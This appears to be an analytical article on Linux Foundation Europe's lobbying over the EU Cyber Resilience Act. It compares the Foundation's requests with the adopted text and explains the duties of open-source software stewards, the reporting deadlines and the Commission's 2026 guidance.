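# Linux Foundation Europe and EU rules on open source: the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act

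## Linux Foundation Europe and how EU law reaches open source

Linux Foundation Europe (LF Europe) is the European arm of the Linux Foundation, a US-based non-profit that hosts Linux, Kubernetes, PyTorch and many other open-source projects, whose licences let anyone use, change and pass on the code. LF Europe has argued in Brussels over how two EU laws should treat open-source software. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), Regulation 2024/2847, sets cybersecurity duties for hardware and software sold in the EU. The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets duties for AI systems and general-purpose AI models according to risk. Both laws ended up friendlier to open source than their first drafts. Even where the final texts match what LF Europe wanted, the match doesn't show that LF Europe brought the changes about, because many organisations lobbied for the same things.

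The Foundation opened in Dublin on 14 September 2022, with its seat in Brussels and Gabriele Columbro as general manager. Linux Foundation Europe (2022) named Ericsson, Accenture, Bosch, SAP and SUSE among the first members, alongside associates such as the Bank of England and the Brussels think tank OpenForum Europe. Its stated purpose was to host collaborative projects in Europe and to help European companies join global ones. The launch announcement came a day before the date on the Commission's draft of the CRA and did not mention the act. Some weeks later, in *Linux Foundation Europe one month in*, Columbro (2022) wrote that his first hire would be a community director in Brussels because of demand from public-sector projects.

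Linux Foundation Europe took up lobbying later. According to Seidel's *Open source dilemma in the EU too*, it began as a legal home inside the EU, chiefly for public bodies and governments. Data protection law and the CRA then added regulatory work, and after about three years, Seidel writes, it had become a "mouthpiece" for open source. Seidel was reporting from the Linux Foundation's own conference in Amsterdam, so this account is close to a self-description, but it fits the order of events.

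Linux Foundation Europe is legally separate from its parent, the Linux Foundation: it gives its legal form as a Belgian private *stichting* (a foundation) and calls itself an independent entity. It had 100 members when it set up an advisory board of 20 organisations, according to E3 Magazine's *Linux Foundation Europe establishes advisory board*, and nearly 200 members and seven projects according to Linux Foundation Europe (2026). Any Linux Foundation member can join free of charge, so the membership count is weak evidence of how many organisations specifically wanted a European lobby.

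### Staff and funding

Columbro spoke for the Foundation until 1 March 2026, when Thierry Carrez took over as general manager. Columbro stays on the advisory board, as he explained in *A New Chapter for Linux Foundation Europe Leadership* (2026). Mirko Boehm, a long-time contributor to the KDE desktop project, joined in June 2023. Three months later he set out the case against the draft CRA in *Will the Cyber Resilience Act help the European ICT sector compete?* (2023). Paula Grzegorzewska, who runs strategic partnerships, came from OpenForum Europe and co-wrote the Commission's 2021 study on the economic impact of open source. Linux Foundation Europe's voice is not sharply separate from its parent's. Cailean Osborne, who has written on European policy, signs as a Linux Foundation researcher. Linux Foundation Europe's staff page leaves him out but includes Steve Winslow, the Linux Foundation's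 vice president for legal and policy matters.

The EU Transparency Register, a public database in which lobbying organisations declare themselves, gives limited information about the scale of this work. LobbyFacts' *OpenForum Europe AISBL*, a page that reproduces one entry, shows a first registration in November 2008, the full-time equivalent of 9.75 lobbyists and no declared costs. Since September 2021, organisations that call themselves non-commercial have not had to give a lobbying budget. The Open Source Initiative (2026), the charity that maintains the standard definition of open source, printed its European chapter's register number on a letter to the Commission. The Foundation's "About" page has an address and a list of policies but no register number, so it is unclear from the page whether the Foundation has one.

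More is public about the income of the parent, the Linux Foundation. Grzegorzewska (2026), in *Linux Foundation Europe’s response to the European Commission’s public consultation*, reports that it has more than 2,000 member organisations and gets roughly 40 to 45% of its funding from the United States, 25 to 30% from Europe and 18 to 22% from Asia and the Pacific, with small shares from elsewhere. No member supplies more than about 3% of the budget, a limit she describes as a deliberate guard against capture.

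The 3% limit does rule out the simplest worry, that one company controls the organisation's positions. It offers less protection against several companies that want the same thing. Fifteen members at the limit would supply 45% of the budget, as much as the whole US share at its highest. A 3% contribution is also a substantial sum. On the 2022 budget of $243.57 million, which Boehm cites, it would be about $7.3 million, while an even split of that budget across the Linux Foundation's 950 or so projects would give each around $250,000.

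Grzegorzewska answers that governance separates money from technical authority. Boards handle strategy and budgets, while technical committees and maintainers, the people who accept or refuse changes to a project, decide about the code. That may well be true, but it doesn't address who decides the Foundation's positions on EU regulations. The Foundation promised its members an advisory board through which they could influence European priorities.

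When the Foundation speaks for "the community", it does so as part of an organisation funded largely by its members' fees, with most of the money coming from outside Europe. This funding doesn't prove that its positions are simply those of industry. Many members both publish shared code and sell products built on it. They gain as publishers if publishing carries no legal duties, but they might also gain as sellers from pushing duties onto whoever wrote the code they reuse, which the Foundation opposed. The funding is a reason to check, for each of the Foundation's requests, whether small projects and unpaid maintainers wanted the same thing.

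### From a shared project to a finished device

Developers call the project that publishes shared code *upstream* and those who build the code into products *downstream*. Boehm's example is a graphics driver, the code that lets an operating system use a graphics chip. The driver might end up in a tablet.

An engineer at a chip company writes code using hardware specifications that the company keeps secret. She submits it to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and maintainers review and accept it. The project then releases the kernel under a licence that allows any use and provides no warranty. A tablet maker downloads the kernel, chooses the settings, combines it with its own hardware and other software, and sells the result under its own name. The tablet maker does not have to contact the kernel project, which may never learn that the tablet exists. Boehm calls this "pulling"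 and likens upstream components to raw materials, which have many uses but are not yet fit for any particular one.

According to Boehm, a security flaw does harm only in a running system, with particular hardware and a particular configuration, and the upstream project often has neither. The person best placed to repair a flaw in the driver works downstream, at the chip company, and sends her repair upstream. Boehm offers this as a reply to the idea that legal duties belong upstream because the people who know the code are there.

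The reply is convincing for drivers. It is less convincing for a general-purpose library, such as one that encrypts network traffic, because the same flaw can appear in every product that includes the library, and the upstream maintainers may be able to fix it fastest. But being able to fix a flaw does not oblige maintainers to fix it for strangers, and that distinction alone can support Boehm's case against upstream duties.

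The engineer in the example earns a salary for her work on shared code. This is typical, according to Boehm, who says developers write the vast majority of open-source software in their day jobs. Companies pay for this work because they need shared code to run on their hardware and because, as Grzegorzewska notes, paying engineers to build a feature steers a project's attention towards it, though maintainers can still reject it.

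Survey figures support part of this. Osborne and Lawson (2025), in *Open Source as Europe's Strategic Advantage*, drew on answers from 316 European participants and found that 42% of organisations contribute to the projects they depend on, 30% use open source without contributing back, and 28% employ full-time contributors. These figures count organisations and don't measure the shares of code that Boehm's claim is about. A few large employers could write most of the code while most firms write none. Grzegorzewska's remark that no European company ranks among the ten largest commercial contributors on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, suggests this may be the case.

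### Placing on the market

Duties under EU product law apply when somebody *places a product on the market*, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. Writing code does not by itself trigger them. A company can supply a product free of charge and still be acting commercially. The CRA applies this rule to nearly every product that contains software and connects to a network or another device, wherever the seller is based, and bars products that fail its requirements from the EU market. The full duties fall on the *manufacturer*, meaning whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name.

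In the example, the tablet maker and the chip company plainly place their products on the market. The kernel is a harder case because it is free, nobody signs a contract for it, and people wrote much of it on company time. The Commission's draft of September 2022 excluded open-source software developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity. If most of the kernel's code comes from people doing their jobs, an exclusion of this kind protects hobbyists but doesn't cover the kernel.

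Boehm proposed instead that releasing software should count as separate from whatever the business behind it sells, if a person can use, change and redistribute the software without dealing with that business. He asked lawmakers to return to the notion of "a commercial entity intentionally placing a product on the market", so that publishing code upstream would create no duties.

The line is clear but generous. A company could release its main program under an open licence, earn its income from support contracts for that program, and have no duties for the release itself. Boehm accepts this because the support contracts would still count as commercial, but a legislator worried about what software hospitals install might not. The adopted CRA partly addresses this problem with a new category, the open-source software steward, for organisations that support such software without being its manufacturer.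 The AI Act, which also ties duties to placing on the market, has its own open-source exemptions.

The argument over the vocabulary continued after adoption. In 2025, APELL, an association of European open-source business groups, submitted *Product regulation must take Open Source business needs into account* to the Commission, which was reviewing the general framework for product law. APELL acknowledged the Commission's efforts to fit terms such as "placing on the market" to software, but still asked it to reflect open-source business models.

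### From the Commission's proposal to the final text

The Commission writes the first draft of an EU law. In the European Parliament, a lead committee then appoints a rapporteur, the member who prepares Parliament's version and negotiates it with "shadow" rapporteurs from the other political groups. Meanwhile the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, prepares its own version. Negotiators from all three institutions then meet behind closed doors in a *trilogue* to agree on one text, and Parliament and Council each vote on the result. Parliament was still preparing its version of the CRA in June 2023, when Bertuzzi reported for the news site Euractiv that the office of the rapporteur, Nicola Danti, had just circulated a third complete revision and that the main groups expected to reach agreement on 5 July.

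Outsiders can lobby at every stage. The Commission invites comments on its proposals, and OpenForum Europe's *The CRA and Open Source Software* (2023) was one reply, backed by the Eclipse Foundation, the Open Source Initiative and three business associations. Members of Parliament meet delegations, and AmCham EU's *Covering the Cyber Resilience Act in Strasbourg* (2023) describes one such visit, in which a business lobby raised the law's scope, incident reporting and the transition period. The trilogue is the least transparent stage, so changes that first appear there are the hardest to trace to anyone.

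The legal force of a concession depends on where it appears in the text. The *articles* of a regulation are binding and create the duties and exemptions. The *recitals*, numbered paragraphs before the articles, give the reasons for them. Courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles, but a recital cannot overrule an article. The Commission issues *guidance* after adoption to explain how it reads the law, but a court may read it differently. An organisation that asked for an exemption in an article and got a favourable sentence in a recital has therefore gained something, but less than it asked for.

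The Commission also adopts binding follow-up rules where the law empowers it to. Slides on the CRA from FOSDEM, a yearly developers' conference in Brussels, list two from December 2025. One describes the product classes that face stricter treatment, and the other sets out when national incident-response teams may withhold notifications. According to the slides, reporting duties start 21 months after the law's entry into force, and most other duties start after 36 months. This leaves considerable opportunity for lobbying after the vote.

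### How to judge influence

The evidence on each of the Foundation's requests consists of the dated request, the legal text before and after it, and the names of others who asked for the same thing.

In a post published on 12 September 2023, Boehm criticised the Commission's 2022 draft of the Cyber Resilience Act. He notes that Council amendments had already addressed some of his complaints, including one about placing operating systems in the strictest product class. Anyone who judged the post's influence by comparing the 2022 draft with the final law would therefore credit it with changes that the Council had proposed before he wrote. The problem is larger for the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, before Linux Foundation Europe existed.

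It is hard to tell how many of the others asked independently, because some of them are connected. OpenForum Europe was a founding associate of LF Europe and Grzegorzewska's previous employer. Carrez is vice-chair of the Open Source Initiative. Both organisations, like the Foundation, signed the open letter on the CRA that the Eclipse Foundation (2023) published that April. Ten signatures on one letter may therefore represent fewer than ten independent opinions. The Foundation may also have contributed to OpenForum Europe's January submission, although it is not listed as a backer.

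A match between a request and the law therefore shows only that the two agree. Stronger evidence that the Foundation caused a change would be a draft that adopts its particular wording, an official who names it as the source, or a request that nobody else had made. General statements of credit are weaker evidence. Columbro wrote on his departure that he was proud of the "constructive role" the Foundation had played on the CRA, a modest claim from an interested party. *Tracking CRA implementation for Free and Open Source Software and its Stewards*, which Aertsen wrote for the Dutch software non-profit NLnet Labs, credits "many independent voices in the community". Osborne and Lawson, in a report that the Linux Foundation itself published, conclude from the CRA and the AI Act that open-source developers need to engage proactively with policy, which suggests that developers had not been early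 and decisive on both laws.

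## The Cyber Resilience Act: what the Foundation asked for and what the law says

The European Commission's *Proposal 15.9.2022, Cyber Resilience Act* (2022) dealt with open source only in recital 10, which contained the exclusion for open-source software supplied "outside the course of a commercial activity". The signs of commercial activity it listed included charging for the software or for technical support, running a platform that earns money from other services, and using personal data for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

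A foundation that gives all its software away could still meet that description by selling support. It was unclear whether a company's regular donation also counted. The Dutch developer Bert Hubert reported that nobody had found a clear EU definition of commercial activity, despite much searching. Hubert (2023), in *EU CRA and the Open Source Ecosystem*, noted that the Commission's non-binding guide to product law suggested that occasional supply by a non-profit might not be commercial. This was little help to a non-profit that publishes regular releases.

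The Linux Foundation took a gloomy view of the draft. According to Ramaswami and Boehm's post *Understanding the Cyber Resilience Act* (8 September 2023), an individual who took occasional donations would probably fall outside the law, but one who took recurring donations from companies would likely have duties under it, as would a non-profit foundation. Anyone covered would have to assess risks, write extensive documentation, affix the CE mark (a maker's declaration that a product meets EU requirements) and tell the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, within 24 hours of learning that attackers were exploiting a flaw. "Critical" products would also need an outside audit. Ramaswami and Boehm put Linux, Kubernetes and the encryption library OpenSSL in the stricter of two critical classes.

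### What the Foundation asked for

LF Europe's first joint appeal was the Eclipse Foundation's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2023), dated 17 April. Twelve organisations signed it, although it has 13 signature lines because the Finnish association COSS appears twice. They made four requests: recognise what is unusual about open source and avoid harming it by accident, consult the community during the negotiations, allow for the variety of ways in which people develop open source, and set up a permanent channel for dialogue. They proposed no amendments. Almost any friendlier text would satisfy the requests about recognition and variety, so a law that meets them is poor evidence of influence.

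Columbro was blunter that week in ITPro's *EU's Cyber Resilience Act would benefit from US' open source approach*, where he asked whether GitHub would have to block open-source downloads in Europe. He worried most about individual contributors, who might fear lawsuits and stop publishing, and conceded that the Linux Foundation was perhaps better placed to cope. Fay (2024) reported in *Europe's controversial cyber resilience law gets a rewrite* that by September Columbro was warning a conference that projects "could be blocked for download into the EU" or carry a disclaimer.

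The threat was plausible for volunteer projects, which lose nothing by turning Europeans away, but less so for projects whose main contributors sell to European customers. Blocking wouldn't have kept the code out of Europe, since the licences let anyone pass it on. Boehm expected commercial intermediaries, mostly from outside the EU, to step in and European businesses to pay them. The text changed before it applied, so this was never tested.

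Boehm's post of 12 September contains the Foundation's most specific requests. He called two changes essential: releasing open-source software should never create obligations towards unknown users, and each manufacturer should answer for the intended use of its own product, "not less, but also not more". He also raised smaller concerns, which in his view did not "break the CRA", about product classes, the confidentiality of vulnerability reports and the liability of code-hosting platforms.

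He also rejected the idea that foundations are rich fronts for large technology companies. Split evenly, the Linux Foundation's 2022 budget would have given each of its roughly 950 projects about $250,000, which he thought might pay for a community manager and a couple of meetups, but not for full-time security staff. Donors also tie their money to particular projects, so the Linux Foundation couldn't move it to wherever a security problem appeared. The Open Source Initiative backed him during the negotiations, arguing in *Diverse Open Source uses highlight need for precision in Cyber Resilience Act* that even the Linux Foundation employs nobody to ensure that code complies and would have to hire "a whole new operating unit".

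The average is a weak guide to what any one project can afford. Many of the 950 projects have no funding, so others must have much more than $250,000, and lawmakers could have put duties only on the better-funded projects. The restriction on moving money is the stronger part of the argument because it applies however large the total is.

### The requests and the adopted text

The table compares these requests with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024). The request for regular consultation comes from the April letter, and the others come from Boehm's post.

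| Request | Adopted text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No duties from merely releasing code | Recital 18: supplying open-source software that its manufacturer does not monetise is not a commercial activity. Article 24: stewards have some duties even so. | Partly met |
| Duties on the maker of the final product | Article 13 and recital 34: the manufacturer answers for the whole product, including open-source components. | Met |
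| Duties limited to intended use | Articles 2 and 13: "reasonably foreseeable use" counts as well. | Not met |
| Operating systems and container software out of the strictest critical class | Annex III: both are now "important" products, operating systems in class I and container runtimes in class II. Article 32(5): open-source products in either class may avoid an outside audit. | Partly met |
| Confidential vulnerability reports, with no forced disclosure before a fix | Article 14: early warning within 24 hours, fix or no fix. Article 16: authorities may delay passing a report on. | Partly met |
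| No liability for code-hosting platforms merely because they host | Recital 20: hosting alone does not make a product available on the market. | Met |
| Regular consultation | Article 9: the Commission must consult the open-source community on implementation and hold sessions at least once a year. Other laws are not covered. | Partly met |

Boehm's test for released code was whether a person can use it without dealing with the business behind it, but the test in the adopted law is whether the manufacturer *monetises* it. Under recital 18, corporate funding, contributions from manufacturers and regular releases do not by themselves make a project commercial. Under recital 15, charging more for support than is needed to recover costs may make it commercial, as may accepting donations that exceed costs. A company that gives away its main program and sells support at a profit therefore probably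 has duties for the release under the law, though Boehm's proposal would have exempted it.

The concession is also in a recital. The binding definition of a manufacturer in Article 3(13) still includes those who market a product free of charge, so whether the Act covers an unpaid project depends on how courts understand "commercial activity". The articles don't define that term, so courts would probably turn to the recital, which reduces the risk for unpaid projects.

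Boehm objected that a foreseeable-use rule could make someone who writes a module for toys responsible for its use in a nuclear power plant. This no longer matters for upstream projects that nobody monetises, because the manufacturer's duties don't apply to them. Companies that sell components still have to consider uses beyond the stated purpose, but only reasonably foreseeable ones, which would hardly include putting a toy module in a reactor. The refusal therefore hurts the Foundation's side less than "not met" suggests.

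Article 32(5) lets manufacturers of open-source products in the "important" classes assess themselves if they publish their technical documentation. Aertsen reports in *What I learned in Brussels* that a Commission official explained the reason at FOSDEM. Users and integrators can inspect open code themselves, so they don't need a third party to vouch for it. Unmonetised projects need no assessment anyway, so the rule benefits companies that sell open-source operating systems or container software, including some of the Foundation's members.

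Most of the smaller gains also predate Boehm's post. According to *But does the revised Computer Resiliency Act text calm open-source fears* (Fay, 2023), the Council's revised text of July 2023 already included a single platform for vulnerability reports and a clearer scope for open source. Boehm acknowledged that Council amendments dealt with hosting platforms.

### The open-source software steward

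The largest addition was the *open-source software steward*, a category that the Foundation's posts had not requested. Article 3(14) defines a steward as a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that has the purpose of giving systematic and sustained support to the development of specific open-source products intended for commercial activities, and that ensures the viability of those products.

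A lone maintainer is not a legal person and so can't be a steward, even if many companies rely on her code. A company that monetises the software is its manufacturer rather than its steward. An organisation that only pays for one security audit doesn't qualify either, because its support isn't sustained. "Intended for commercial activities" refers to what others do with the code. Under recital 19, it is enough that manufacturers who build a component into their products regularly contribute to it or help to fund it. Support can mean hosting the code, running the collaboration platform or steering development. OpenSSF's *OSS and the CRA* (2025) gives OpenSSF as a possible example, as the steward of Sigstore, a set of tools for signing software.

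Article 24, *Obligations of open-source software stewards*, sets out the duties. A steward must document, in a form that authorities can verify, a cybersecurity policy that *fosters* secure development and effective handling of vulnerabilities by the project's developers. The policy must also encourage voluntary reporting and the sharing of information about vulnerabilities. When market surveillance authorities (the national bodies that enforce product rules) ask, the steward must give them the policy and cooperate with them to reduce risks.

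Stewards must also report some problems to the authorities without being asked. They must report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that they take part in developing the product, and severe incidents that affect the systems they provide for development, such as a break-in on the server that hosts the code. After a severe incident, they must also inform users. Boehm wanted to rule out this kind of obligation towards users whom the steward may not know.

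Enforcement against stewards is mild. Article 64(10) exempts them from administrative fines for any infringement, and under recital 120 member states should not impose other financial penalties on them. Lasota notes in *The CRA and the Challenges of Regulating Cybersecurity in Open Environments* that authorities can still demand corrective action. Stewards may not affix the CE mark, so a manufacturer cannot treat a steward's support as proof that a component complies.

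### One library under both texts

Suppose a non-profit hosts a library for encrypting network traffic. It gives the code away, employs two developers and relies on yearly donations from companies whose engineers also contribute to the library. Router makers build the library into their products.

Under the 2022 proposal, the non-profit would have been a manufacturer if those donations made the supply commercial, and on Ramaswami and Boehm's reading they probably did. Its two employees would then have had to assess the risks, list the library's components, declare conformity, affix the CE mark and report exploited flaws within 24 hours. If the library fell into the same class as OpenSSL, the non-profit would also have needed an outside auditor. The router makers would have had to meet the requirements for their routers in any case.

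Under the final law, the non-profit is a steward as long as the donations don't exceed its costs. It writes its policy and answers the authorities' questions. If attackers then exploit a flaw in the library, the non-profit must notify the authorities because its employees help to develop the code, but it doesn't have to write the fix. A router maker that finds the flaw must fix it in its routers, tell the non-profit and share any code it wrote for the fix. If the non-profit fails to notify the authorities, they may order it to correct the failure, but they can't fine it.

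The answer is less certain if the non-profit sells support at a profit and spends the surplus on its mission. Recital 15 treats paid support as a possible sign of commercial activity, but Recital 18 exempts development by non-profits that put all earnings after costs towards not-for-profit objectives. In *EU CRA*, a clause-by-clause reading of the December 2023 text, Hubert interprets the exemption as covering this case. A for-profit company selling the same support could not rely on the exemption.

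### Where the steward category came from

The April letter and both September posts don't mention stewards. Boehm proposed returning to the notion of a commercial entity placing a product on the market, which would have left foundations with no duties.

Lawmakers were already looking for a way to spare open-source developers. Eight days after the April letter, a parliamentary committee debated a report in which Danti, the rapporteur, tried to avoid placing too much responsibility on these developers, according to Agence Europe's *Cyber Resilience Act, 'Danti' report seeks to avoid placing too much responsibility*. The letter came too late to explain the report. DevClass reported that in July the committee approved its text by 61 votes to 1, with 10 abstentions, and the Council agreed its own position. Ramaswami and Boehm mention one amendment under discussion that would have exempted projects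 with a "fully decentralized development model".

The steward category appears in drafts that Hubert described shortly before the political deal of 1 December 2023. He called them "newer versions" and discussed the Council's text separately, so the category most likely entered during the trilogue. Stewards had much heavier duties in these drafts than in the final law. They had to remediate vulnerabilities "without delay", test the software's security, distribute patches securely and report incidents within 24 hours, although they already faced no financial penalties. The definition was also muddled, because an organisation that governed a project could be a steward only if nobody controlled the project's development.

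Open-source organisations seem to have commented on the idea of a separate category for stewards rather than proposed it. The Drupal Association's *Update on Drupal's response to the EU's proposed Cyber Resilience Act* describes weekly calls, hosted by OpenForum Europe, in which projects reviewed drafts during the negotiations. The group saw that a separate category offered flexibility but warned that stewards might lack the authority over projects that the definition assumed. The Apache Software Foundation's *Update on EU Software Regulation* says that "policy makers" introduced the concept after the community had explained a great deal to them, although Apache had reason to credit the community instead. Neither account identifies which of the three EU institutions wrote the first version.

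Lobbying more plausibly affected how demanding the duties were. Between Hubert's draft and the final text, the duty to fix flaws became a duty to have a policy that encourages fixing them, and the unclear test of collaborative development disappeared. Both changes are consistent with the Drupal group's warning, though nobody has linked either one to a particular comment.

The evidence is strongest for OpenForum Europe's role in this campaign, because it comes from other organisations. The Eclipse Foundation's *Good News on the Cyber Resilience Act* calls OpenForum Europe's part in connecting the groups "pivotal" and singles out its adviser Ciarán O'Riordan. The Open Source Initiative also thanks OpenForum Europe for coordination. Eclipse says it helped to organise two open letters itself and dealt with the Commission, Parliament, the Spanish presidency of the Council and national officials.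 It lists the Linux Foundation among nine organisations that raised awareness, and says the list is incomplete.

The Open Source Initiative made Boehm's central demand eight months before his post. In January 2023, it asked lawmakers to exclude all activity before commercial deployment and to keep responsibility for CE marks away from anyone who doesn't profit directly from deployment. The Initiative's *The European regulators listened to the Open Source communities!* declares this recommendation "accepted and implemented". That is right about CE marks but slightly overstated about the rest, since stewards have duties before anyone deploys the software commercially. Lasota, who counts 57 mentions of open source in the final law, attributes the change to the organisations' collective effort.

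### Reactions to the final text

In January 2024 Boehm told Fay that the act was "not as threatening to the open source community as it once was". He praised it for separating development from distribution and for defining commercial activity more clearly. He thought the stewards' regime was "not yet clearly defined, but sounds reassuring". He now worried most about the technical standards, because the official European standards bodies had no record of working well with open-source foundations.

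In *EU Cyber Resilience Act Takes a Leap Forward*, OpenForum Europe's director, Nummelin Carlberg (2023), welcomed the exemption for unmonetised open-source software but warned that the law remained a regulatory challenge for companies that monetise theirs. The Open Source Initiative passed on a related concern from Debian, a volunteer-run Linux distribution, that "digital artisans" who use open-source software at small scale would need guidance.

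Amanda Brock, chief executive of the British open-source body OpenUK, objected to the Act's definition of open source. She argued that it did not match the accepted open-source definition, the long-established definition of free software, or definitions that the Commission had used before. The Foundation called the definition "reasonable". Brock hoped that it might be corrected when the EU's lawyer-linguists checked the text before adoption, but recital 18 still requires source code that is "openly shared" and a licence that makes it freely accessible, usable, modifiable and redistributable. Most well-known projects meet that test easily, but a company that gives the source code only to its paying customers might not, even if it uses a recognised open-source licence.

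## Applying the steward rules: guidance, standards and the Foundation's own duties

The CRA's first duty for manufacturers took effect on 11 September 2026. They must now notify the authorities when attackers exploit a flaw in one of their products, or when a severe incident affects a product's security. ENISA's website for these notifications, the Single Reporting Platform, opened the same day. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the duty also covers products already on sale, but manufacturers need not report exploitation they knew about before that date.

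The security requirements for products, the CE mark and all the duties of stewards apply from 11 December 2027. The stewards' date caused some confusion. LF Energy, the branch of the Linux Foundation that hosts software for the energy sector, told its projects that stewards must report from September 2026. Two weeks before the deadline, the Eclipse Foundation's mailing-list message *ENISA's Single Reporting Platform feedback collection space* gave the same date. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) may have contributed to the confusion, because it gives the September date for manufacturers and then describes the stewards' duty without a date.

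Stewards' reporting duties start later than manufacturers' because they depend on a different article. The European Union's *Article 71 Entry into force and application* (2024) sets an early date for Article 14, which covers manufacturers' reporting. Stewards have to report only because Article 24(3) extends parts of Article 14 to them, and Article 24 has no early date. ENISA confirmed this reading in October.

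Until then the effect on open-source projects is indirect. A router maker that traces an exploited flaw to an open-source library has to report it and may ask the library's maintainers for help, as OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) points out.

### The Linux Foundation as a steward

The Linux Foundation hosts projects through several legal entities, and each will act as the steward for its own projects, so LF Europe should be the steward only for the handful of projects it hosts itself. LF Energy's *CRA Guidance for Linux Foundation Projects* says these entities will register on the platform, meet the deadlines and file the reports, so that projects need no compliance staff. A project has to record whether its software is meant for commercial use, name its steward in its public security file, and alert the steward immediately if it learns of an exploited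 flaw or a severe incident.

This requires much less than the new compliance unit the Open Source Initiative had expected. One security policy and one contact point can serve many projects, although a project may write its own policy.

A steward's reporting duties depend on what it does for each project. OpenSSF's *Stewards Playbook* counts help with releases or vulnerability handling, as well as writing code, as involvement that can require a steward to report exploited flaws. A steward that provides only governance, branding, events or fundraising has nothing to report.

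Most developers of Linux Foundation projects work for other employers, so for many projects the Foundation's reporting duty may cover little more than break-ins on its own servers. LF Energy still asks maintainers to report every exploited flaw. This goes further than the law requires, but it is sensible because a maintainer dealing with an attack shouldn't have to work out how closely the steward is involved in the project.

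### One report, step by step

Suppose a maintainer of a library hosted by the Linux Foundation learns at nine on a Monday morning in early 2028 that attackers have used a flaw in the library to enter a company's network. The duty applies because Linux Foundation staff help develop the library and handle its vulnerability reports.

The maintainer alerts the steward's CRA contact and keeps working on the fix. The steward must then choose the right national incident-response team (CSIRT), normally the one in the country where it takes its cybersecurity decisions. A steward with no establishment in the EU looks first at where its authorised representative acts for the most products, then at importers, then at distributors, and finally at where most users are. A free library rarely has an importer or a distributor, so a US entity may well have to go by where most users are. But upstream projects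 often don't know who uses their code, as with Boehm's graphics driver. If the steward picks the wrong team, the notification may be invalid and the steward may have to submit it again.

A member of the steward's staff signs in with a personal EU account and sends an early warning by nine on Tuesday, 24 hours after the steward became aware of the exploitation. The warning lists any countries where the steward knows the software is available. By nine on Thursday, 72 hours after becoming aware, the steward must send a fuller notification describing the general nature of the flaw and the attack, any measures it has taken and any that users can take. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For a severe incident, it is due one month after the 72-hour notification.

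ENISA normally receives each notification at the same time as the CSIRT, which passes it on to its counterparts in other countries where the software is available. In exceptional cases the CSIRT can delay passing it on, for example at the steward's request.

The example assumes that the maintainer told the steward immediately. According to ENISA, the reporting deadlines run from when the steward becomes aware, but maintainers are usually not the steward's employees, and it is unclear whether the steward counts as aware once a maintainer knows. If it does, a maintainer who waits two days to tell the steward has already made it miss the first deadline. Two months after the platform opened, OpenSSF (2026) reported that people at a workshop in Prague were still asking which flaws they must report and how the duties of stewards and manufacturers differ.

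### What the Commission's guidance settles

The European Commission published draft guidance on the CRA on 3 March 2026 and adopted the final version on 27 July. The guidance is not binding, but it clarifies several points that the law left open. The table shows how the draft treats common ways of paying for open-source software.

| What the publisher does | Is the software on the market? | Resulting duties |
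|---|---|---|
| Invites donations and gives everyone the same releases | No | None for an individual; an organisation may be a steward |
| Gives security updates only to donors | Yes | Manufacturer |
| Gives the software away and sells optional support separately | No | None for an individual; an organisation may be a steward |
| Sells an edition with support and gives away a nearly identical one | Only the paid edition | Manufacturer of the paid edition; an organisation is also the steward of the free one |
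| Gives away an app through which users buy its other services | Yes | Manufacturer |
| Is a non-profit, earns money from its free browser and spends the surplus on its mission | No | Steward, if it meets the definition |

The final version makes the same distinctions about donations, optional support and free editions, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

The Commission's guidance on paid support brings the CRA closer to Boehm's 2023 proposal. Under recital 15, a company that gave away its main program and sold support at a profit seemed likely to be a manufacturer. The Commission instead considers whether people must pay for the software itself, including its maintenance. If they can download it freely and buy support separately, the Commission's view is that the company hasn't placed it on the market. The Commission also doesn't treat a donation link as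 evidence of a profit motive, even if the donations exceed the costs. A court could still give the recital more weight.

The match with Boehm's proposal is only partial, because the company may still have a steward's duties for the free release. A company that bundles support into a paid edition also has a manufacturer's full duties for that edition, even if the free one works just as well.

The guidance also makes clear that stewards need not be non-profits. In one of the Commission's examples, an organisation publishes a free JavaScript library and uses it in a product it sells. The organisation is the manufacturer of the product but only the steward of the library. Many of the Linux Foundation's corporate members publish code in this way. A large software company can therefore neglect a widely used library without risking a fine under the steward rules, although it must still check the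 library before building it into its own products.

Individual developers get more certainty too. People are responsible for a project if they publish it and have primary control over its development and releases. Someone who only contributes code is not responsible for the project, even if they have permission to change the main copy. An individual may charge for support bundled with the software if the price only covers costs, which can include reasonable living expenses. The Commission also confirmed that software doesn't count as open source if a company shares the source code only with paying customers.

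These readings were already in the March draft, so they can't have come from any reply that LF Europe or OpenSSF sent to the consultation. Earlier discussions are a more likely source. According to the European Commission, open source representatives sit on the expert group that advises on the CRA, but their membership doesn't show who proposed which reading. The consultation did affect other parts of the guidance. In *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomed changes on points it had raised in April, including the risk that routine security fixes would trigger disproportionate compliance work.

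### Two organising efforts and the late standards

LF Europe and OpenSSF began a joint initiative in January 2025 to prepare projects and companies for the CRA. OpenSSF's Global Cyber Policy Working Group has since published checklists and guides for manufacturers, maintainers and stewards. The Eclipse Foundation leads a separate group, Open Regulatory Compliance, which grew out of an agreement among seven foundations to develop common standards. The Linux Foundation was not one of the seven, which TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common standards for EU’s Cyber Resilience Act* lists as Apache, Blender, Eclipse, OpenSSL, PHP, Python and Rust.

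The two efforts overlap. Rybczynska (2025) presented a white paper on stewards in *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act*, and OpenSSF's playbook also covers stewards at length. The Eclipse-led group has collected developers' complaints about the reporting platform to pass on to ENISA.

Both groups have an interest in the technical standards. A *harmonised standard* turns the law's general requirements into specific ones. Once the EU publishes a reference to the standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that follows it meets the requirements the standard covers. Boehm doubted that the official standards bodies could work well with open-source foundations.

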